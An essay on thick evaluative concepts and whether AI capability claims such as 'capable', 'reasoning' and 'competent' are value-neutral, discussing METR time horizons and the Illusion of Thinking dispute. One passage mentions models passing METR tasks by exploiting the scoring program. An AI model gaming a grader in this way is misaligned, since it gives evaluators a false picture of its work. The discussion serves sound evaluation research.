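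Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare thick concepts to colours. Everything red is coloured, but no further concept combines with "coloured" to make "red". They think brutality is likewise a way of being bad, although no description combines with "bad" to make "brutal". The comparison shows how one concept could entail another without containing it. However, it fits poorly with Roberts's version of the view, because on Harcourt and Thomas's version a brutal act has to be bad.

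In later work, Roberts proposed that a property is evaluative if it meets three conditions. It has an intrinsic link to human concerns, various lower-level features can each give rise to it, and none of those features guarantees it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this on the property of believing that lying is wrong. That belief concerns human life, and different brain states might each give rise to it without guaranteeing it. Yet saying that someone holds the belief only describes them. Roberts could reply that the property has the wrong sort of link to human concerns, but would then have to say what the right sort is.

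### Separating the parts without a matching description

On the simplest separable analysis, calling an act "tactful" means that it has certain descriptive features and is good for having them. An outsider could then look for the features and ignore the praise. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, concede that McDowell's argument is persuasive against analyses of this kind, which they think suit a slur such as "Kraut" but not a virtue word. They object that critics have refuted only the most simple-minded version of the separable view but believe they have refuted all of it. In more careful versions, the evaluation helps determine which cases the concept covers.

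Stephan Burton proposed such an analysis in 1992. He suggested that to call an act courageous is to say, roughly, that it is good "in virtue of some particular instance" of sticking to one's guns when the personal risk is great. The act need not be good overall, since other considerations can outweigh this goodness. The word "particular" matters because sticking to one's guns is not always good, and whether it is good in a given case depends on circumstances that the definition does not list. An outsider could therefore identify everyone who sticks to their guns at great risk and still not know which of them are courageous, even though the analysis keeps description and evaluation separate.

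The Stanford entry asks what determines which details matter, and whether anyone could pick them out without already understanding courage. If not, the analysis is circular, which would disappoint people who hoped to explain thick concepts in terms of simpler ones.

Blackburn gives a cruder example of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They might not apply the sneering word to Luciano Pavarotti, however large he was, because they admired him too much. Both the description and the contempt are plain, yet the contempt helps decide whom people call "fat". Roberts adds that this reply works only if no manageable set of rules covers the exceptions. Otherwise, anyone could add those rules to "fat" and get a description that picks out the same people.

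Elstein and Hurka offer two patterns of analysis. In the first, the description specifies only a general type of feature, and evaluation determines which features of that type count. For example, a distribution is "distributively just" if it is good and has features as a distribution, not specified in the definition, that would make any distribution good.

On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, two people can share the concept of distributive justice and disagree about what makes distributions good. One may think that happiness is justly distributed when everyone gets an equal share, and the other that people should get what they deserve. They would be using different concepts if "just" meant "equal, and good for being so" to one of them and "deserved, and good for being so" to the other. The descriptive part of the concept still excludes some uses. Calling a generous act towards a stranger "distributively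 just" misuses the phrase, because the act is not a distribution.

Dancy had objected to a similar proposal by Allan Gibbard about "lewd". "I just don't understand the notion of 'not enough descriptive meaning,'" he wrote, since any amount is enough to be the whole meaning of some term. Elstein and Hurka agree, but the descriptive part of "distributively just" covers all distributions, so an evaluation has to separate the just ones from the rest.

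Their second pattern, for virtues and vices, has an evaluation embedded in it. A courageous act is good, and it involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm, which makes any such act good. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation mattered more than their deaths. Someone who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Suppose an employee sacrifices her career in a purely symbolic protest against her company's conduct. People who value symbolic acts in themselves may call her courageous, while those who care only about results will call her foolhardy. An outsider who has no idea which ends are worth pursuing can't tell courage from foolhardiness.

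The embedded judgment is about the goal, whereas McDowell and Williams considered only evaluations of the act. This difference matters because people can make the embedded judgment without thinking about courage. For example, they could judge Greek civilisation worth promoting even in peacetime, when nobody had to be brave for it.

The same pattern accounts for Putnam's examples. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some evil out of desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons neither desired their patients' pain nor were indifferent to it, so they were not cruel. The person who debauches the youth is cruel because wasting a great talent is an evil even when it causes no pain.

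A defender of fusion could accept the form of these analyses but reject their order of explanation. Elstein and Hurka, for example, analyse integrity as sticking to a significantly good goal despite temptations and distractions. On their account, a man who keeps adding to his beer-mat collection while the Nazis rise around him doesn't show integrity, because his goal isn't significantly good. But perhaps nobody can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for integrity without first having a view about integrity.

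Elstein and Hurka accept that this is logically possible but find it deeply implausible. It would mean someone could know that a goal is good enough for courage, good enough for benevolence and worth supporting with money, and still not know whether it is good in the way integrity requires. They also think the goal's value explains why the act is courageous, rather than the reverse. The Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth saving. Their reply is strongest for virtues that aim at some further good, as courage usually does, and it isn't obvious that it works as well for tact.

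Kyle's Expansion View avoids a matching description differently. "Chuck is ready" can mean that he is ready to party or ready for work, depending on the conversation. Kyle thinks that thick concepts are thin ones with this kind of detail already filled in. "Admirable" would be "worthy" expanded to "worthy of admiration", and "kind" would be "good to someone as an end". The thin concept is a genuine part of the thick one, but removing it need not leave a description that covers the same cases. Kyle's rough analysis of "courageous" is "true to a good cause despite risk", and grasping it requires a view about which causes are good. As the Stanford entry points out, many reckless acts also seem to fit this analysis.

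These analyses show that the parts could be separate. Blackburn also argues that they have to be, because otherwise nobody could criticise a thick concept properly. His example is calling adult women "cute". He thinks that people who do this are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration, desire or envy. In his view, a critic needs to identify that appearance and then say that it does not merit the response.

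But a rough description is enough for the criticism. Defenders of fusion can agree that "cute" always has something to do with looking infantile and unthreatening, as long as that isn't all it describes. They can then say that nothing of that sort is a good reason to admire an adult. Blackburn's argument shows that critics need some neutral way to indicate what they are talking about, which is much less than a matching description.

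### How much the outsider's failure proves

Defenders of separability don't all concede the same kind of failure by the outsider. Roberts notes that Elstein and Hurka's analyses assume that if certain features make one distribution good, they make every distribution that has them good. If the egalitarian is right about justice, "equal" covers exactly the just distributions, and an outsider could in principle stumble on this. Elstein and Hurka can therefore say that the meaning of "just" won't be enough to help the outsider, who will very probably fail, but they can't say that success is impossible.

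Burton and Blackburn can say that it is impossible, if no rules can be stated for how context affects goodness. Elstein and Hurka could say so too if they gave up their assumption. They point out that if general principles can't capture judgments about what is good, they can't capture judgments about anything defined in terms of goodness either. So the separable view is consistent with even the strictest reading of McDowell's second premise.

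Millgram reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a shared evaluative outlook is supposed to do. If it plays no part in deciding which cases a concept covers, it could matter only as motivation. People who are bored by stamps won't bother to learn a collector's jargon, but a determined outsider could still learn it. If the outlook does help to decide which cases count, it is no surprise that no description covers the same cases, but the concept could still have two parts. "Delicious", for instance, might combine "food of a certain kind" with "I like it".

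He also doubts that a fact is evaluative just because people need a certain outlook to notice it. People need livers to discern any facts at all, and nobody concludes that facts and livers are inseparable. The analogy is effective against Williams's suggestion that an observer has to take up a community's perspective. It is less effective against shapelessness, because on that view evaluation is what the cases have in common, not just an aid to noticing them.

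Millgram separates McDowell's argument from Putnam's broader argument that facts depend on values. Putnam imagined "super-Benthamites", people whose values are so alien that they would come to describe almost every human situation in different terms from ours. Millgram compares the two vocabularies to two sets of cookie cutters. Each group could accept that the other's facts are facts but think they are the wrong ones to care about, so values would affect only which facts people select. Putnam replies that a description omitting what matters is not fully acceptable, and therefore not true. But this reply depends on his theory that truth is a kind of idealised rational acceptability, which is far more controversial than the observation that people use words like "cruel".

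Blomberg finds the argument "remarkably weak" as an attack on non-cognitivism. To refute that view, McDowell needs the further claim that if values are only attitudes, people can use a moral word consistently only by applying it to one natural kind of thing. Gibbard and Blackburn reject that claim. For Blackburn, people are consistent enough if they worry when they react differently to two cases and can't point to a difference between them. He thinks "funny" has no descriptive shape, but does not conclude that funniness is, like mass, a feature of the world. Even a proof of shapelessness would therefore leave room for the view that values are distinct from facts.

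If outsiders really would fail, then Descriptive Equivalence is false, and at least some thick terms have no neutral description that covers the same cases. Fusion would follow only if separating a concept's parts required such a description, and the analyses by Burton, Elstein and Hurka, and Kyle indicate that it does not. But separating a concept's parts does not let people apply it neutrally. Elstein and Hurka can state the value judgment inside "courageous" and debate it on its own, but they still have to make that judgment before they can say whether the employee who protested was courageous.

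## "Capability" as a description and as a standard of success

Being able to do something means being able to succeed at it, and someone has to decide what counts as success. The several recent accounts of capability all leave choices of this sort to the evaluator. This matters for people who think description and evaluation can be separated, because "capability" ought to be one of the easier words for them. Unlike a judgment about courage, the claim that a model can add two numbers doesn't seem to depend on which goals are worth pursuing.

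### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model is not capable of something merely because it has done it. They give the example of a program that picks every word fragment at random. It could produce any text, including a correct mathematical proof, but hardly anyone would call it capable of mathematics. A single failure is also poor evidence of inability. In another of their examples, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get one wrong because the room is dark. Someone without the skill might get them all right because he had memorised those particular vases, or because the forgeries happened to be in worse condition.

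Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities, the model must reliably succeed at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X. They put "tried" in quotation marks and don't assume that a model has a will.

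They suggest a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The evaluator changes something that matters to the task and checks that the output changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that it doesn't. If a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding the numbers, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If a user had told the model to answer 57 to everything, it would also get the original question right, but it would fail the first half of the test.

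This kind of check has exposed mistakes. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an early language model, scored well on judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by relying on shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

The account also explains why evaluators use "helpful-only" models. Safety training usually makes a model less likely to try to do something harmful, but not much less likely to succeed when it does try. The account has trouble with an imaginary model trained so well that no prompt could get it to try. Harding and Sharadin think most people would say that this model had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. They could repair the account by requiring that the model have a reasonable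 probability of taking some action that leads to success, but someone would then have to decide what probability is high enough.

### Capabilities as dispositions

A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities are dispositions, as fragility is. An engineer measures fragility by keeping the glass the same and varying the force. An evaluator measuring skill at arithmetic should likewise keep the model the same, vary whatever makes sums difficult, such as the number of digits or steps, and record how the probability of a correct answer changes.

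They distinguish capabilities, which vary with how demanding the task is, from propensities, which are also dispositions but vary with the incentives to do the task. A model might be able to write a convincing lie but have very little tendency to tell one.

Harding and Sharadin's account gives a yes or no answer, whereas this one gives a curve. That suits the neutral reading, since an evaluator can publish the whole curve and let other people decide which part of it counts as "can". It might also allow evaluators to study harmless tasks and extrapolate to dangerous ones that they can't ethically run. But, as Voudouris and colleagues admit, there is no mature theory of which features make a task hard for a model. Physicists know that force breaks glasses, but evaluators can only guess that the number of digits in a sum makes it hard for a language model. The curve also plots successes, so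 the evaluator must decide what counts as success before drawing it.

### Scores as inferences

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, that inferring ability from a benchmark score, such as 70%, requires a theory of capability, which evaluators usually adopt without stating it. The usual practice of averaging the answers treats every question as equally informative. With item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, evaluators instead infer a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, accounting for each question's difficulty and how well it distinguishes strong test-takers from weak ones. Other theories divide ability into skills. Calculating 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires both addition and subtraction, but a test-taker who has both skills may still make a mistake, and one who lacks them may guess correctly.

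Jo and Wilson compared four theories on the same two benchmarks. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four tasks from each benchmark, including finding rhyming words, recommending films and recognising sarcasm. They used several phrasings of each question because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. The first theory averaged the answers, the second was item response theory, the third treated skills as separate, and the fourth arranged skills in a network where some depend on others.

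The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a word-categorization task, and item response theory gave it a lower ability for sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. The theory that treated skills as separate could explain a model's bad film recommendations only by poor social reasoning. The network also included world knowledge, so gaps in that knowledge could explain many of the same errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

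The experiment is a demonstration on fairly weak models, using maps of skills that Jo and Wilson drew themselves. It does show that a capability score can depend on a theory, but that is different from depending on a value. Whether a model recommends the wrong film through ignorance or poor social skills seems to be an empirical question that a further test could help answer. A value judgment is more likely when evaluators decide what a higher score should mean, which is the first thing Jo and Wilson ask them to write down. Average performance, mastery of particular skills and economy of effort are all legitimate answers, and evidence alone can't show which one someone ought to want.

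### What counts as success

Almost nobody will dispute what counts as success at addition. At the other extreme, Harding and Sharadin think the ability to write beautiful poetry may be unsuited to any fixed benchmark because it is partly subjective. An evaluator who reports that a model can write beautiful poetry has to rely on someone's view of which poems are beautiful, so the description of what the model can do contains an embedded evaluation, in this case an aesthetic judgment. A report that a model can give wise advice would also contain an embedded evaluation.

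Most capabilities that developers test fall between these extremes. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, mainly uses software tasks that a program can score automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole. Code can pass every automatic check and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept. Both ways of grading measure something real, and which one deserves the name "software engineering ability" depends on what people want from software. Choosing between them is a prudential judgment, though a fairly mild one, and an evaluator could avoid most of the problem by reporting both results.

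METR also has people review runs in which a model may have passed by exploiting the scoring program, and changes the score where necessary. The reviewers need to understand what the task was for, because the exploit satisfies the literal test. But they don't need to think the task was worth doing, and someone who opposes all automation could recognise such a cheat as easily as anyone else.

### How much help is fair

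Harding and Sharadin require only that a model succeed under some set of conditions, so they favour giving each model the prompts that suit it best. They criticise the evaluation framework HELM for using the same prompting strategy with every model. HELM's developers defended this by arguing that prompts are part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do differs from what its users can do with it. Both ways of comparing models make sense, but they measure different things. Someone choosing a product for untrained staff may reasonably prefer the uniform prompts.

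Without some restriction, "the prompts that suit it best" would include a prompt containing the answer. The requirement that the model be trying excludes this, because a model that repeats what it has just read is not solving the problem. But the requirement doesn't specify how much effort evaluators should spend looking for a good prompt, or whether they may train the model further. Harding and Sharadin treat a model with further training as a new model, but accept that if very little training is enough to produce an ability, the original model probably had it already.

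How much effort counts as "very little" depends on whom the evaluator has in mind. An ordinary customer can change only the prompt, while someone who stole the model could retrain it for weeks. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model keeps the general ability but lacks the more specific ability to cause harm when people use it through the filter. Deciding which of these abilities to investigate requires a partly political judgment about which people pose a threat and how much protection the public deserves. Once the amount of effort is fixed, though, what the model achieves with it is a matter of fact.

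Evaluators can also measure how much a change in set-up affects their results. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed the infrastructure it runs them on. It attributed only a relatively small share of the resulting change in scores to the new infrastructure (METR, 2026). This is reassuring about one source of error, but it provides little evidence about elicitation in general, since METR was not trying to find out how much better a model could do with weeks of specialised prompting or training.

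### How reliable is reliable?

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people, and models are usually several times faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

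The best public model's 27-hour figure is the length of task, measured in a programmer's working time, that it completes half the time. A programmer who failed at half of her assignments would probably not keep her job, and the figure is much smaller at a higher success rate. METR usually assumes that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so each time task length doubles, the log odds of success fall by the same amount, which is the slope of the curve.

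Suppose that the slope is 0.7 per doubling. This number is invented for illustration and is not METR's estimate for any model. It makes the arithmetic easy, because each halving of the task then roughly doubles the odds of success. At 27 hours the odds are even. At 13.5 hours they are about 2 to 1, and at a little under 7 hours they are 4 to 1, which is a success rate of 80%. In general, the horizon at success rate p is 27 hours divided by 2 to the power of ln(p/(1 − p))/0.7, which gives these results:

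| Required success rate | Odds of success | Time horizon with the invented slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 107 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 6.8 hours |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 17 minutes |

So a single curve can support the claim that a model can do tasks of more than a hundred hours, or that it can do only those that take a quarter of an hour. The invented slope may even be too steep, and a shallower one would make the choice of success rate matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only a little over one hour.

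METR uses 50% rather than something like 99% for practical reasons. Accurately measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. In January, a METR researcher estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths (METR, 2026). Broken tasks would also matter far more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

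These are good technical reasons for METR's main purpose of tracking how fast models are improving. The trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimated rate of progress. The same note warns against concluding that people can hand over any task shorter than the 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Whether a given job needs that reliability depends on how bad its failures would be and how easily someone would notice them. The choice of 50% therefore becomes a prudential judgment when someone uses the horizon to say what a model can do.

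A model with a 50% success rate can always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it would be more accurate to say that GPT-5 had the ability to do some of these tasks but not others than that it half had a single ability to do two-hour tasks.

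Some purely technical choices also change the results substantially. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper when it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. Choosing a curve involves no moral judgment, and statisticians can do it by checking how well each curve predicts held-out results.

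Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's older set of 228 tasks this way. They found that difficulty for AI models rises fairly steadily with the time people need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. If the same is true of the newer tasks, the 17 minutes in the table means little, because a 17-minute task would be hardly any harder for a model than a 3-minute one. A better description of the facts would then make one of the possible standards less useful, without anyone having to decide how much reliability people need.

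The human times involve choices as well. METR counts only successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. Its January note says that the ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer, and that top engineers would have been faster than the people METR hired. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28–47% but change the horizons' doubling time by less than 10%. How to treat failed attempts is a statistical question, but whether to compare a model with a typical professional or with the best engineers at an AI company depends on whose work people are thinking of replacing.

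The commentator Ramez Naam makes a broader complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates METR-style horizons from another index of model ability and finds that, at an 80% success rate, they are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for real work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the ways of judging them are so different. But METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and both sets of horizons could correctly describe how the same models perform against different standards.

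### The capable poisoner

The simplest argument for a neutral reading is that people can call someone capable without approving of them. A capable poisoner kills the intended victim and perhaps avoids being caught. Someone who calls the poisoner capable is comparing the poisoner's results with the aims of poisoning, which the speaker may find revolting. "Capable" here works like "good" in "a good knife". If success is always relative to a standard, people who describe a thing's capability are saying whether it meets that standard, without saying whether anyone should want it to.

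The linguistic tests mostly support this. "The model is capable of designing a nerve agent, and that isn't good in any way" is not contradictory. People who reject traditional sexual morality avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste, but people who are horrified by nerve agents have no reason to avoid asking whether a model is capable of designing one. "I find this calculator capable of long division" sounds odd as an expression of taste and would more naturally be read as reporting a test result.

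The adjective on its own behaves differently. "I find her capable" and "a highly capable model" are both natural, and the second usually sounds like a compliment. This is probably because listeners assume, when a speaker doesn't say what someone is capable of, that it is something worth doing. "She is capable, but I don't mean that as praise" is a little strange but hardly contradictory. The praise can be cancelled, then, but as with "good", that is only weak evidence that the word is neutral.

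Whether "capability" is used as praise or as a warning also depends on who is using it and why. Voudouris and colleagues observe that developers and journalists celebrate capabilities, such as writing code, whereas safety researchers warn about propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users. But safety researchers also warn of "dangerous capabilities". The same sentence about a model's capability to find flaws in software could appear in a product launch and in a safety report. Customers would take it as a reason to buy the model, and officials might take it as a reason to restrict it. If praise were part of the word's meaning, safety researchers would be praising the model for the ability they were warning about. It is much more plausible that readers supply the attitude themselves, based on what they think about finding flaws in software and who is likely to do it.

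An opponent can accept all of this and still object that nature doesn't set the standard, such as whether a capable poisoner must avoid detection or how many failed attempts are too many. People settle these questions by thinking about what poisoners want, or about what the police need to know. Without such a purpose, there would be no reason to group together the various acts that count as succeeding. This resembles Williams's point that people can extend a concept to new cases only if they see what interest it serves.

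But an evaluator can recognize an interest without sharing it. A detective can work out what a poisoner would count as success, and can do so more accurately by ignoring her own feelings about murder. Similarly, an evaluator can describe what a thief, a hospital or a software company would want from a model, and then test whether the model provides it. She has to make a value judgment of her own only if the standard itself contains one, as with beautiful poetry, or if she has to decide whose standard to use. In the second case, her judgment determines which question she asks but not the answer, and defenders of value-neutrality have always allowed values to influence that choice.

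A footnote by Harding and Sharadin makes this defence harder. They point out that evaluators may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all, and conclude that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. If that is right, a model that succeeds one time in fifty might be "able" to produce hate speech but not "able" to write working software, partly because hate speech is harmful. The harm would then affect whether the ability claim is true, not only whether anyone investigates it.

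A defender of neutrality can reply that the footnote fails to separate the ability from the level of concern about it. The model does each thing one time in fifty, and people have good reason to worry about the hate speech at that rate and to be unimpressed by the software. This seems the better way to describe the case, because it keeps all the information and lets people with different values agree on the facts. But it works only if the evaluator publishes the rate, the conditions and the test for success. If the evaluator says only that a model "can" do something, readers have to assume a required rate themselves. A company that wants to automate its accounts may assume something near 99%, while an official worried about an attacker who can easily keep trying may think 20% is plenty. In the invented example, the company would be talking about tasks of 17 minutes and the official about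 tasks of 107 hours.

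## "Reasoning" and "competence" as words for doing something well

An evaluator who calls a model capable has to say what it is capable of, and other people can then argue separately about what standard it should meet. "Reasoning" and "competent" seem to include a standard in their meaning. Someone who drifts between unrelated thoughts isn't reasoning, and a surgeon who keeps making avoidable mistakes isn't competent, whatever anyone thinks of surgery. If those standards are moral or practical, evaluators who use these words are making value judgments even when they publish every score.

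### Two senses of "reasoning"

Researchers who test language models define reasoning in different ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey, defines it as the process of drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. A person can do this well or badly. An earlier survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), defines it as thinking "in a logical and systematic way", so a person who thinks illogically isn't reasoning. *Language and Thought* (2025) judges reasoning by its results, and counts a system as successful if it regularly makes "reasonably good inferences" in many domains without merely memorising.

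In ordinary English, "reasoning" can mean either a process or a process done well. "His reasoning was terrible" is not a contradiction, so the word can refer to the process alone. But people also say "that isn't reasoning, it's prejudice" about someone who did go from premises to a conclusion. The word "artist" similarly has a descriptive criterion and an evaluative one.

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, and gets 1/4. The answer is right but the method is invalid, since it would also turn 16/65 into 1/5. The pupil has reasoned in the process sense but has not reasoned correctly, and would still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only final answers.

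A pupil argues that all birds can fly and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly. This argument is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. A logic teacher would accept it, but a biology teacher would reject it because penguins cannot fly. "Reasoning correctly" can therefore mean taking valid steps or reaching true conclusions.

Suppose someone opens a three-digit lock by trying every combination from 000 upwards. The conclusion is true and the steps are valid, since one of the thousand combinations must work and the earlier ones didn't. Many people would still hesitate to call this reasoning. They may be thinking of how well the method would work on other problems. Trying every combination would take far too long on a twenty-digit lock, but someone who worked out the first code from a clue might be able to open that one too. Or they may simply admire insight,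 which this method doesn't need.

### What "not real reasoning" can mean

People who say a model's success is "not real reasoning" may be making a factual claim, applying an ideal or refusing to give the model credit. One way to tell is to ask what evidence would change their minds. Someone who would be persuaded if the model did equally well on reworded problems is making a factual claim. Someone who thinks reasoning requires a humanlike process is applying an ideal, but researchers can look for that process once the person has described it. Someone whom no evidence would persuade is probably refusing to give the model credit.

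*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes the factual kind of claim. It argues that a test of intelligence should examine how a system produced its answers, and that benchmarks are "of no value" for this because nobody can validly infer a cause from its effect. The pupil who crossed out the sixes shows that the worry is reasonable. But scientists often infer causes from effects by ruling out alternatives, as researchers did when they wrote examples on which BERT's shortcuts would fail.

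Other disagreements are mostly about the word "reasoning". Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that models reason by imitating thinking out loud, then testing and revising what they produce. They also think this reasoning is brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense. A critic could accept this description and expect the same successes and failures from the model, but conclude that it isn't reasoning. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that it still matters whether "Do models reason?" is a well-formed question, but acknowledges that some people will care only about whether the outputs are more often correct.

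Even if calling something "reasoning" evaluates it, the standards in these examples are mostly validity and truth, which are not moral, prudential, political or aesthetic. A poisoner, for example, can calculate a lethal dose by valid steps. Validity and truth are cognitive values, which the value-neutrality thesis permits. An evaluator who reports that a model's proof is correct is therefore evaluating the proof but remaining neutral, unless Longino is right that even cognitive values are political.

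This defence works best for deduction. When evidence only makes a conclusion more likely, someone has to decide how strong a "reasonably good" inference must be. When a model reasons about what somebody ought to do, such as whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth, a grader may need a view about honesty and kindness to mark the answer, and the score would then contain an embedded evaluation. The preference for insight over brute search may also be partly aesthetic, since people who value elegance can prefer a short proof to an equally valid long one.

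### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out their working at length before they answer. These included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers worried that models had already seen many of the problems in mathematics benchmarks, so they used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty.

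One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles were swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty.

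On easy puzzles, models without the extra working did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero on the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes eleven.

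Shojaee and colleagues used "reasoning" in both senses to describe these results. They used "reasoning effort" for the amount of working, measured in tokens, and described the fall in accuracy as a collapse of reasoning. A model that wrote many pages of confused working would show a great deal of reasoning in the first sense and none in the second.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the failures came mostly from the design of the experiment. Lawsen's most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong on puzzles that cannot be solved.

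Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks needs roughly 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen needs 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, which Lawsen accepted was well short of the limit. He suggested they were cutting their answers short anyway, as one model did when it wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

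The Apple team answered its critics in an appendix to a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking*. The team dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but noted that most models were already failing with three. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for running out of space to be the cause. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier, when the researchers removed the randomness from how it chooses words, so that randomness was not the main cause of the failures either.

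These were disagreements about behaviour, and evidence largely settled them. Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. The Apple team seems to have been right that length limits don't explain the early mistakes.

The disagreement about Lawsen's programs was different, because both sides could accept that a model might write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi and also fail to list the moves itself. Lawsen took the program as evidence of intact reasoning, and said that evaluations should distinguish "reasoning from typing". The Apple team thought that using outside tools makes a system more helpful but "does not improve their reasoning", and compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integrating by hand. The team added that solutions to these puzzles were probably in the training data. An unfamiliar puzzle could help answer the factual question of whether a model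 is recalling a program, but whether carrying out 255 moves without a mistake is part of reasoning or only clerical work depends on what someone wants to use the word "reasoning" for.

Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports a related objection from Sean Goedecke, who thinks the puzzles test the ability to follow algorithms like a computer more than the reasoning that mathematics requires. Since then, AI models have solved open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they can't have memorised the proofs because nobody had written them. This counts strongly against the Apple team's suggestion that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", at least if finding new proofs is reasoning.

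But the later results don't show that the 2025 models could have listed the moves for eight disks. Success in mathematics refutes the Apple team's broader conclusion, but if Goedecke is right that the puzzles test a different skill, it can't refute what the team found about the puzzles. The team's introduction described the failure more narrowly, as one of "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", which fits the evidence much better.

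### Two senses of "competence"

Lawsen's defence of the models resembles a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what they actually say. Someone who loses track of a long sentence because they are tired or distracted may still know the grammar. Similarly, a model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.9999 and never corrects itself has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. It might know how to solve a puzzle and still usually fail to write out an answer of that length.

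Competence in this sense is descriptive. A linguist can work out what speakers of a dialect know without thinking that the dialect is better or worse than any other. But an evaluator can excuse any failure by saying that the model has the competence and something interfered. To test the excuse, the evaluator has to remove whatever supposedly interfered and see whether the model improves.

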